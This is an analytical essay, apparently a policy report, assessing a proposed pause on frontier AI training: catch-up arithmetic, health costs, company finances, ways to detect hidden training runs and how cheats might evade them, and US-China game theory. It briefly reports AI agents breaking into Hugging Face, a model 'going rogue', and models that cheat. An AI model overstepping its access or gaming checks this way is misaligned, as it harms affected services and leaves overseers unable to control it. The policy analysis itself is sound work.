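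The reply is that developers have not yet solved the safety problems of current models. In September, Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A method that cannot stop today's models from cheating is unlikely to stop more capable ones. Most published safety research was also done on models much less capable than today's frontier models, so researchers would begin a pause with plenty of new material to study.

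Both sides are probably right about different periods. In the first year or two of a pause, researchers would have more to study than they could get through. Later they would have methods that worked on every existing model, and someone would eventually have to train a larger model to find out whether the methods worked on that too. A long pause would therefore be more useful if it allowed occasional large training runs, closely supervised, as experiments.

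Christiano suggests using the time to prepare to stop later, which depends less on new models. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, oversight and risk management to stop when it matters most. People can train inspectors and agree on procedures without knowing what the next model will do. Constantin's list of what Hendrycks wants done during a pause does not include this preparation.

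### The catch-up problem

During a pause on training, chipmakers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so companies could use several years of improvements at once when it ended. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has objected to a moratorium on these grounds. He argued that by the end of one, a talented programmer might have the power of a data centre at home, and safety would depend on strangers instead of a few companies that know one another.

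A simple example shows how large the jump could be. Suppose that each year the same money buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation count twice as much. Suppose also that, without a pause, companies would double their spending on the largest run every year. If the last run before the pause counts as 1, then after *t* years:

without a pause: (1.4 × 2 × 2)^t = 5.6^t

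on the old budget, once the pause ends: (1.4 × 2)^t = 2.8^t

The last column below shows a third case, in which companies may keep training during the pause as long as no run uses more operations than the last run before the pause. They gain from better algorithms but not from better chips.

| Length of the pause | Largest run if there had been no pause | Largest run on the old budget when the pause ends | Run of the old size, with better algorithms |
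|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 31 | 7.8 | 4 |
| 3 years | 176 | 22 | 8 |

Without a pause, a company that trained a new model every six months would scale up by a factor of about 2.4 each time. After a strict three-year pause, it could scale up by a factor of 22 in one step, which is between three and four ordinary generations. The pause would still have slowed the company down overall, because without it the company could have scaled up by a factor of 176. But its safety team would have had no chance to study the models in between.

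The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A critic might object that algorithms have recently improved faster than I assume here. If they trebled each year, the step would be 74 instead of 22. If companies also kept doubling their stock of chips to serve customers, they could switch those chips to training when the pause ended, and the step would be 176.

The last column of the table points to a trade-off between halting progress during the pause and limiting the jump when it ends. If the limit allows runs as large as the last one before the pause, companies keep adopting better algorithms and reach 8 by the third year. The jump at the end is then only from 8 to 22, but the frontier has moved a long way during the pause. If the limit is a tenth of that size, the best new model reaches only 0.8 after three years, which is much closer to a real halt but leaves the full jump for later.

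One answer is to restart in stages. A government might allow a run of 3 when the pause ended and triple the limit every six months, with safety tests before each increase. On the same assumptions, the limit would take two years to overtake what companies could do on their old budget. But the limits would have to account for better algorithms. If the law counted only operations, a company could use a run of the old size to train a model worth 8 on the first day.

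Another answer is to limit chips as well as training. If nobody could use more computing power after the three years than before them, the step would fall from 22 to 8. The limit would not slow progress in algorithms, and it would have to cover the chips that run finished models, since most of those chips can also train new ones.

Both answers assume a planned end to the pause. An indefinite pause might instead end suddenly if a new government repealed it or a rival broke it, and companies would then be under pressure to skip the stages.

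### Who works on healthcare

Hendrycks played down one cost of a pause by saying that some frontier laboratories have one person or nobody working on healthcare. This is untrue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hindustan Times' *How OpenAI plans to win the healthcare industry with ChatGPT AI* names a head of health AI, a healthcare strategy lead and a physician network lead at OpenAI, and reports that more than 260 doctors help improve ChatGPT's medical answers. Many of the doctors may not be employees, but the three leads alone exceed Hendrycks's figure. OpenAI also has a head of life sciences research. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced new tools for hospitals on 16 November, two days before Hendrycks spoke.

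Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical biology experiments near San Francisco. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the field was already one of the company's biggest areas of investment by headcount and resources (The Korea Times, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026). He gave no number and has an obvious reason to make his department sound important. But Anthropic also bought Coefficient Bio, a biology start-up, for about $400 million in shares. *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the purchase brought in fewer than ten people, most of them former researchers at the drug company Genentech.

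Hendrycks said "some" laboratories, and Constantin does not report which ones he meant. Hendrycks might have been thinking of xAI, whose staff he knew as an adviser. His broader point, that companies put more effort into coding because it brings in the money, may well be right.

### Medicine and mathematics without larger models

The exception for narrow models protects only the medical progress that comes from narrow models. General models have started to take over some of the work. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 could design small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, such as a protein that some cancers use to evade the immune system. The model wrote code to generate the proteins' shapes, a specialised model proposed the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. A partner laboratory tested 322 of the proteins, and 35 (about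 11%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

OpenAI acknowledged that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported higher success rates, though these depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them. In a computer test of designing proteins around a given feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. OpenAI's model was much worse than a specialised model at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence, averaging 0.38 against 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, said that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News'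 *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

For now, the exception would preserve much useful work in biology. It would preserve less each year if general models keep improving relative to narrow ones, because the best tool for a job would increasingly be one that was illegal to build.

General models have gone further in mathematics. Christiano and Wiblin treat it as a field AI has already automated. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics as their pretraining loss fell. These are general models, so an exception for narrow models would not have covered their training.

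Scientists could keep using GPT-6.2 and Claude during a pause, and they have hardly begun to explore what these models can do. But they would lose whatever the next models would have made possible.

The loss would take longer to show in medicine, because finding a promising molecule is only an early step. If a drug takes twelve years to reach patients and the search for a molecule takes three of them, a model that finished the search instantly would still leave nine. Much of the remaining time goes on trials in people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* that, according to Anthropic, difficulty enrolling patients, rather than the science, delays up to 80% of trials. ICON, a company that runs trials, is giving Claude to 40,200 staff and could continue under a pause.

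A delay would still lead to deaths. Amodei has written that a disease killed his father only a few years before a cure arrived. About 60 million people die each year. If better models would eventually prevent one death in twenty, and a pause put this off by three years, 9 million more people would die. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so on this count the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

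That is a low bar for anyone who shares Hubinger's view that the chance is above 10%. People can do the same calculation and oppose the pause if they think extinction is very unlikely, or if they take the danger seriously but expect the catch-up at the end of the pause to cancel out the gain in safety.

### Living on inference

Hendrycks would let companies keep selling inference, but their income does not yet cover their costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and reportedly lost about $39 billion, according to Hindustan Times. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported. Those figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion, which OpenAI would have had to cut by just over half to break even on the same revenue.

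Stopping the biggest training runs would save some of this, though perhaps not quickly. Developers get much of their computing power through long contracts, and they have to pay whether or not they use it. By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including data centres and leases of up to 30 years. These companies made their plans expecting demand for AI to keep growing. Companies could use idle training chips for inference, but only if customers wanted that much more of it, and the extra supply would push prices down.

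A pause would have opposing effects on developers' revenue. A developer now has to replace its best model every few months or lose customers to a rival, so each model has little time to earn back its cost. Under a pause, a model could stay on sale for years. But competitors that were slightly behind could catch up by training up to the limit, and once several companies sold equally good models, customers would choose the cheapest.

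Selling inference could probably support a smaller business, with fewer researchers and less computing power, but the prices investors have paid would be much harder to justify. The Korea Times put Anthropic's potential value at $2 trillion before the company listed its shares, a price that makes sense only if its models become far more useful. Google could rely on advertising, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business. If they had to cut costs quickly, safety research that brought in no revenue would be easy to cut, even though the pause was supposed to give that research more time.

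## Whether enforcement would require mass surveillance

A pause would give safety teams more time only if all developers stopped training, including any who hoped to gain by continuing in secret. According to Constantin, Hodak told the DealBook panel that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

In its strongest form, the objection is that a government could not forbid training without knowing which programs people run, because training is arithmetic, which every computer does. A student can train a small language model on a gaming PC, and nobody outside the room can tell that the student isn't playing games. Watching the famous laboratories would not be enough, because a ban would make cheating more valuable by leaving anyone who trained a better model in secret without competition. An indefinite ban would also become harder to enforce over the years, as better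 chips and methods put forbidden training runs within reach of more people.

Most of the concern about mass surveillance applies to a ban on all training, which Hendrycks did not ask for. A fast gaming PC that sustained 10^14 operations a second would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so inspectors would not need to monitor a student using one. The objection about better training methods is much harder to answer.

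Hendrycks had written about controlling chips before the summit. In a 2025 paper on deterrence, written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of Scale AI, he likened AI chips to weapons of mass destruction. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman discusses the paper alongside proposals to make chips report their location and to let the US government disable misused ones remotely. These controls apply to equipment rather than people, but they would still give a government power over computers it doesn't own.

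### How many chips a secret run would need

How many places a government must watch depends on how many chips a forbidden run takes:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large run, the speed assumed earlier. Completing 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) therefore takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6), or about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they use about 40 megawatts in total, as much as 30,000 American homes. Few organisations own a site that uses this much power, and none could disguise it as an office building.

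In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model to some level takes 29,000 chips 100 days, two years later about 800 chips (29,000 ÷ 6²) could do it in the same time. The table continues the calculation and adds a slower rate for comparison.

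| Years into the pause | Chips needed if algorithms become six times as efficient each year | Chips needed if they become twice as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 800 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 130 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 900 |

At the faster rate, the secret training run would need only a small part of an ordinary commercial data centre after two years and a single server after five.

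These figures assume that chips get no faster, which favours the inspector, and that the cheat knows the best methods, which favours the cheat. Their most doubtful assumption is that algorithms improve as fast during a pause as before it. Researchers find better methods partly by testing them on large clusters. A pause that took those clusters away would probably slow this work, but one that let companies run thousands of small experiments might not. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones, so a cheat with few chips would benefit less from these improvements.

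A cheat would gain little by matching a model already on sale, so the runs that matter are larger than 10^26. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. At the sixfold annual rate, 2,800 chips could repeat that run in the same time after two years, and 13 chips could after five. A run ten times larger would become equally easy only about 15 months later, so the size of the original run matters much less than the rate of progress.

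Hodak is mostly wrong about a pause of a year or two, because a government would have to monitor only large data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests an even simpler rule as a stopgap, requiring companies to devote all their computing power to running inference for outside customers. An indefinite pause would need increasingly wide monitoring or a limit on something else, such as the supply of chips or research into better algorithms. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* suggests that every such policy may have a "breakdown point", at which training runs become too small for a government to police.

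Lowering the limit on training would give governments more warning. *AI Breakout Time: A Mechanism for an Enforceable AI Pause*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the closer legal models are to dangerous ones, the less time a cheater needs to build a dangerous one, partly because the legal models would help build it. But a lower limit would also mean inspecting more sites from the start.

During a pause, both better algorithms and continued chip purchases would make enforcement harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that pause while their computing power doubles every six months. A country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it did so after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the other country must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs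 more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

The months are only illustrative because they come from assumed values. Regardless of those values, a pause that stops training but lets companies keep accumulating chips becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. Hendrycks's proposal, as Constantin reports it, limits training but not chip purchases.

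### What inspectors could check

A government would first have to find the chips. Fithian points out that they are expensive and leave long paper trails. A business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authority to claim the deduction. A register of chips, owners and locations would show who could carry out a large training run. Krueger (2026), who belongs to the same group as Fithian, writes in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that the group's analysis suggests governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips.

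The remaining 0.1% could still matter. If the world had 20 million H100-class chips, that share would be 20,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about five months if one owner held them all. They would more likely be scattered among many owners, but after two years of sixfold progress a small share of them would be enough. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. China had not agreed to those controls, so the estimate is better evidence of how badly a register might work without a government's help than of how it would work with that help.

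A register mainly exposes the business records of companies that own data centres. It also exposes their customers if it covers rented chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that in November Washington said data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. To obey such a rule, a cloud company has to know who its large customers are, much as a bank does, but people with a laptop and a chatbot subscription would notice no change.

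The chips' electricity use can reveal what they are doing, which their location cannot. In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at the same time and then exchange corrections, so their power use rises and falls in step. Requests from chatbot users, by contrast, arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training when an operator hides it among declared inference. Varying the amount of real work in each round was the only disguise that weakened the detector, which still caught most disguised training within a day over a long run.

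A power meter is one of the least intrusive tools available because it cannot reveal anyone's conversations. But it works only where somebody has installed it, and it might miss training in which the chips are not synchronized. Network traffic offers another clue, since chips training one model in several buildings must send each other huge files of corrections, while chatbots mostly send text. An inspector could measure the volume of traffic without reading its contents. Engineers are finding ways to train with less communication, however, so this clue will probably become less reliable.

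Chips could also record and report their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), from a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, considers chips that would verifiably report how much computing a job used while keeping its details private. A regulator could then add up the parts of a run that a company had split among several sites. Most chips now in use were not built for this, and an owner with physical access to a chip can try to tamper with it.

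For existing chips, inspectors would need a way to confirm that declared inference is really inference. *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expresses confidence in such checks only if they meet at least one of three demanding standards. Operators could prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation. They could wipe the chip's memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run kept losing its progress. Or a trusted machine could recompute the chip's answers closely enough that almost no hidden data could leave the building disguised as ordinary output. The post says its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

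Recomputing answers also raises the most serious privacy problem of the methods discussed so far, because the trusted machine has to process the same questions as the original chip, including ones about people's medical worries and companies' unpublished plans. Engineers might be able to seal the machine so that inspectors see only whether the answers match, but users would have to trust that the seal works.

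Measuring chips would not reveal every breach. A company might give an old model a little more reinforcement learning than the rules allow, or let its agents take over AI research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they could read, but not change, staff communications, work logs, code and records of computing use. This would be exhaustive surveillance of the employees, some of it by a foreign government. But it would cover several thousand people at a few companies, which already run the monitoring systems the inspectors would use. The inspectors would not detect breaches at undeclared laboratories.

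An employee might report a laboratory that secretly broke a pause, since a training run on 29,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and accountants. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who warn of serious dangers, and a pause law could add a reward, as American securities law does for people who report fraud. Relying on whistleblowers requires no routine monitoring, although a false report could expose an innocent company to a search. Whistleblowers are least likely to come forward from a small, loyal team or in a country that imprisons informants, and a small team would be enough to break the pause once training runs needed fewer chips.

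The last method is to control the supply of new chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. The machines' mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The paper describes three measures as sufficient today: tracking every new chip from the factory to a controlled site, refusing transfers to anyone outside the system, and halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. It describes a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible at present because of the size and complexity required.

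*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to enforce a halt to chip production. Governments could look for new factories under construction, restrict lithography machines and silicon wafers, inspect existing factories, and use satellite images and electricity records to confirm that closed factories stay closed. These measures would intrude on a few large companies and hardly anyone else. A LessWrong post, *we need a hardware moratorium now*, recommends this approach over monitoring how people use chips because "it is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab". A 40-megawatt datacenter is not easy to hide, but hiding one becomes easier as training runs shrink. Restricting the supply of new chips also would not address the chips that people already own.

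### Berkeley's "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a global pause that relies mainly on controlling the chip supply. They call it a "hardwired" pause and have in mind one lasting about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became available, owners would gradually retire the old ones.

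An inference-only chip is possible because training changes a model's parameters and inference does not. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict the operations needed only for training. In the strictest design, the manufacturer builds one approved model's parameters into the circuits, where nobody can rewrite them. Chips like this already exist but sell poorly because better models soon make them obsolete, a problem that a pause would remove.

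The study assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused, but does not assume that they trust each other. Governments would have to register nearly all existing chips that can train models and check on them until their owners retired them. To get well beyond Astra, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for commercial inference. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the Mona Lisa. Scientists could still train models for declared projects in internationally run "scientific preserves".

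On these assumptions, the researchers conclude that a global pause is feasible and could last a decade or more if training does not become efficient too quickly. In an article in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen caution that governments might lose patience, the count of existing chips might be incomplete, and the owners of approved models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

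The design deals with the problem in Gan's model, because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink during the pause. The condition about efficiency matters more than its place in a list of caveats suggests. If efficiency grew sixfold every year for ten years, it would increase about 60 million times, and a single H100 could do the equivalent of a 10^26 run in 70 minutes. Progress would surely run into some limit before then. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, after ten years 28 chips could do the equivalent of that run in 100 days, and about 100 could repeat the Astra run. Inspectors would be looking for equipment that fits in a few racks, and their best hope would be that hardly any working training-capable chips were left outside the preserves.

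The timeline for suitable chips is also uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warned that owners could probably adapt some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training fairly easily. Manufacturers would have to deliberately design the new chips to be bad at training, and well-funded engineers would try to get around the restrictions. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computing goes into generating attempts at practice tasks. A cheat might generate the attempts on legal chips and adjust the model's parameters on a small hidden cluster. Chips with one model built in would make this harder, because they would keep generating attempts from the original model instead of the updated one.

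### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares runs, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that relies more on inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines the plan. Owners would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Devices there would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training, and officials would track new chips to ensure they went only to monitored sites. The treaty would also restrict research that could undermine it, such as work on more capable general models or on training across scattered computers.

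MIRI's draft sets the size at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips and forbids training runs above 10^24 operations. At the speed used above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that total, so algorithms could improve somewhat before unregistered clusters became a threat. But 16 chips fill two servers and cost about half a million dollars. Many universities and start-ups own that many, so inspectors would deal with thousands of organisations instead of a few dozen.

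The restriction on research would address the weakness in the other schemes. If researchers stopped looking for more efficient training methods, the number of chips needed for a dangerous run would fall more slowly. But to enforce the restriction, officials would have to know what computer scientists were working on. Developing an algorithm requires no factory, and a good idea may fit on one page, so a ban would be hard to enforce without reading private messages or relying on colleagues to inform on one another.

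The plan would let people keep using existing models, because its authors do not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If a model that dangerous were created, *The Closing Window* says, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters that could run it. This requirement comes closer than anything else in these schemes to Hodak's surveillance state.

It also gives supporters of a pause a good reply to Hodak. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so once dangerous models exist and copies have leaked, governments may feel they have to watch everyone with a few servers. Watching the few sites that could train such models would be less intrusive. This reply persuades only people who already think the next models might be that dangerous, and it supports a pause only while the sites remain few.

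### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Advocates often cite nuclear inspection as evidence that governments can control a dangerous technology without watching the whole population. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American and Soviet inspectors worked at each other's missile sites. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are closer to what a pause would need. Its inspectors measure nuclear material at declared plants, seal containers and install cameras, and people who live near a reactor barely notice.

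AI chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. They are scarce and expensive, a few suppliers make them, and anyone who wants to do something dangerous needs a lot of them. But most power reactors run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can allow the peaceful use and concentrate on more highly enriched material. They can't make a similar distinction with today's AI chips, because the same hardware handles both training and inference. The Berkeley design for inference-only chips is meant to make that distinction possible.

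The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and that figure has remained useful for decades because physics sets the minimum. No comparable minimum is known for AI training. It's as if the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell by five-sixths every year. Training also leaves less evidence for inspectors. A swab from a wall can reveal traces of enriched uranium years later, but a chip that has finished a training run looks like any other. The trained model is a file, which a thief can copy and send abroad in hours.

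In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited only the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret effort to build a bomb. The agency later sought broader powers, including access to undeclared sites. AI inspectors would probably follow the same path, starting with declared data centres and asking for more authority after the first serious evasion.

Gan also notes a problem that Coe and Vaynman identified in a 2020 study of arms control. The openness that lets one country verify an agreement can make the country it inspects less secure. An inspector who sees enough of a laboratory to rule out secret training may also see methods worth stealing. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to prefer power meters and sealed machines to people reading code.

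### Who would hold the power

The harshest critics object to the concentration of power more than to the loss of privacy. An opinion article on Dossier, first published by American Greatness, calls MIRI's draft treaty "complete tyranny over the AI ecosystem". It defends people who want to compute lawfully and freely, and argues that open-source models are the best protection against powerful companies and regulators. The article is a polemic, and it wrongly describes the treaty as a plan to hold back AI permanently, when the draft is meant to last until development can proceed safely. But it is right that the treaty would gather chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research.

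The restriction on research is the hardest of these to defend in a free society. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his code, and courts ruled that source code is a form of speech. A ban on publishing more efficient training methods would face the same objection in the United States. A rule about clusters of 29,000 chips would be much easier to defend, because it regulates industrial equipment without restricting what people write.

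David Sacks, who stepped down as President Trump's AI adviser in March, predicted after the midterms that Democratic legislation would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he was referring to a federal department that would have to approve each frontier model before release. He expects officials to use that power to make developers suppress opinions they dislike. That concern has little to do with a limit on the size of training runs, because an inspector can count chips without checking what a model says about politics.

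His warning applies better to the Berkeley chips. If a chip runs only approved models, whoever approves them decides what AI everyone may use. Officials would have little discretion if the list were limited to models that existed before the pause, but a lot if they could add or remove models. The restriction would especially hurt developers of open-weight models, because users could no longer run their own modified versions on new hardware.

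Power might become concentrated even without a pause. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes two speakers at the Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, debating how to regulate the pace of development. Both thought that too much regulation could leave a government in sole control of a very powerful technology, and that too little could leave one laboratory or one government in the same position. Hodak's objection covers only the first danger. Someone who also fears the second has to weigh the known intrusion of enforcement against a speculative concentration of power.

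Lawmakers could limit surveillance by law, for example by denying inspectors any power over people and organisations with fewer than 1,000 training-capable chips. On the figures above, a training run that now takes 10^26 operations would fall below that floor in a little under two years if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, and in almost five if their efficiency only doubled annually. The government would then have to persuade the legislature to lower the floor or accept that some prohibited training could escape inspection. Inspectors could not gradually extend their reach from data centres to start-ups and university departments without a public legislative vote.

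## Whether a pause could hold against China and other rivals

Inspectors might find every large training run in the United States and still have no authority over one in China. How much this matters depends on who would stop. One company can stop alone, and Axios reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States can stop every developer within its reach. All the states with leading developers can also stop together, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states.

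Constantin does not report which of these Hendrycks wanted. Hendrycks talked about politicians in Washington and regulation in 2027, so he was probably thinking of an American law, at least at first. Such a law would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek, which is in Hangzhou.

### When it pays to race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or to stop. If we leave catastrophe aside for now, racing while China stops is worth 100 to the United States, because it brings a commanding lead. If both stop, each keeps its present position and today's AI, which is worth 60. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the expense and added risk of war reduce the value to 50. Stopping while China races is worth 20. The values for China are the same with the roles reversed.

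Now add the danger. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries, whoever causes it, and *p* is its probability, so:

expected value = score × (1 − p)

The table assumes that nothing goes wrong if both countries stop. In the low-danger case, *p* is 5% if one races and 10% if both do. In the high-danger case, the figures are 50% and 70%.

| Choices | Value to the US without a catastrophe | Low danger | High danger |
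|---|---|---|---|
| US races, China stops | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Both stop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| US stops, China races | 20 | 19 | 10 |

When the danger is low, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 95 instead of 60 if China stops, and 45 instead of 19 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 45, though each would get 60 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. As with companies, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspection.

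When the danger is high, a country does better to stop if its rival stops (60 against 50), but it still does better to race if its rival races (15 against 10). So each country would stop if it could check that the other had. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

A country moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt when racing alone becomes worth less than 60. With these scores, that happens once *p* for a single racer passes 40%, a probability few governments would believe. But in the table, a catastrophe is only 20 points worse than losing the race. If a government scored extinction at −1,000, racing alone would be worth 100 − 1,100p, and the threshold would fall to about 3.6%. Two officials can therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about racing if one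 thinks domination by the other country would be nearly as bad as extinction.

A joint stop also becomes more attractive if winning the race is worth less. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, since rivals might steal the model or keep nuclear forces that could survive an attack. If racing alone were worth 70 instead of 100, and a catastrophe still 0, a country would prefer a joint stop once *p* passed 14%. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they argue that such a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and that it undermines liberal democracy.

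### How long the American lead would last

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On the test used for this figure, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But in April, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged an earlier DeepSeek model to be about eight months behind the frontier (Inc. Russia, 2026).

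Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months and that the gap could grow to nine. On the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. When the best models already score above 80 on a test, they have little room to pull ahead, so a lead of a few points can represent months of work. The gap in months is more useful for judging a pause, and six to nine months is a reasonable estimate. That estimate leaves out any models that American companies have trained but not released.

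If American developers slow to a fraction *f* of their former speed while Chinese developers carry on at that former speed, then:

time until China catches up = lead ÷ (1 − f)

An eight-month lead would last 16 months if American training ran at half speed, and eight months if it stopped completely. Amodei made the same point in the September essay that proposed pacing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

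American export controls are meant to lengthen the lead. After Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese clients, Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips to depend less on foreign ones. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, many people think that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distilling American models, though several deny it.

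However, the controls leak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes allegations that a group of companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned in November amid the scandal. The stock market then fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Even a perfect agreement would leave some models beyond anyone's control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model's parameters after a developer publishes them. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so people around the world already have copies, which they could keep using and modifying during a pause. If Chinese developers caught up with the American frontier during a pause and published their model, every other country would have it too, including any that had refused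 to join an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has committed to slowing down. In July, after the OpenAI incident, Trump raised the possibility of more controls on AI development, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. In September, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump called it a conspiracy, as ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* recounts. By early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was planning a more modest US proposal for a system through which the United States and China could warn each other of AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

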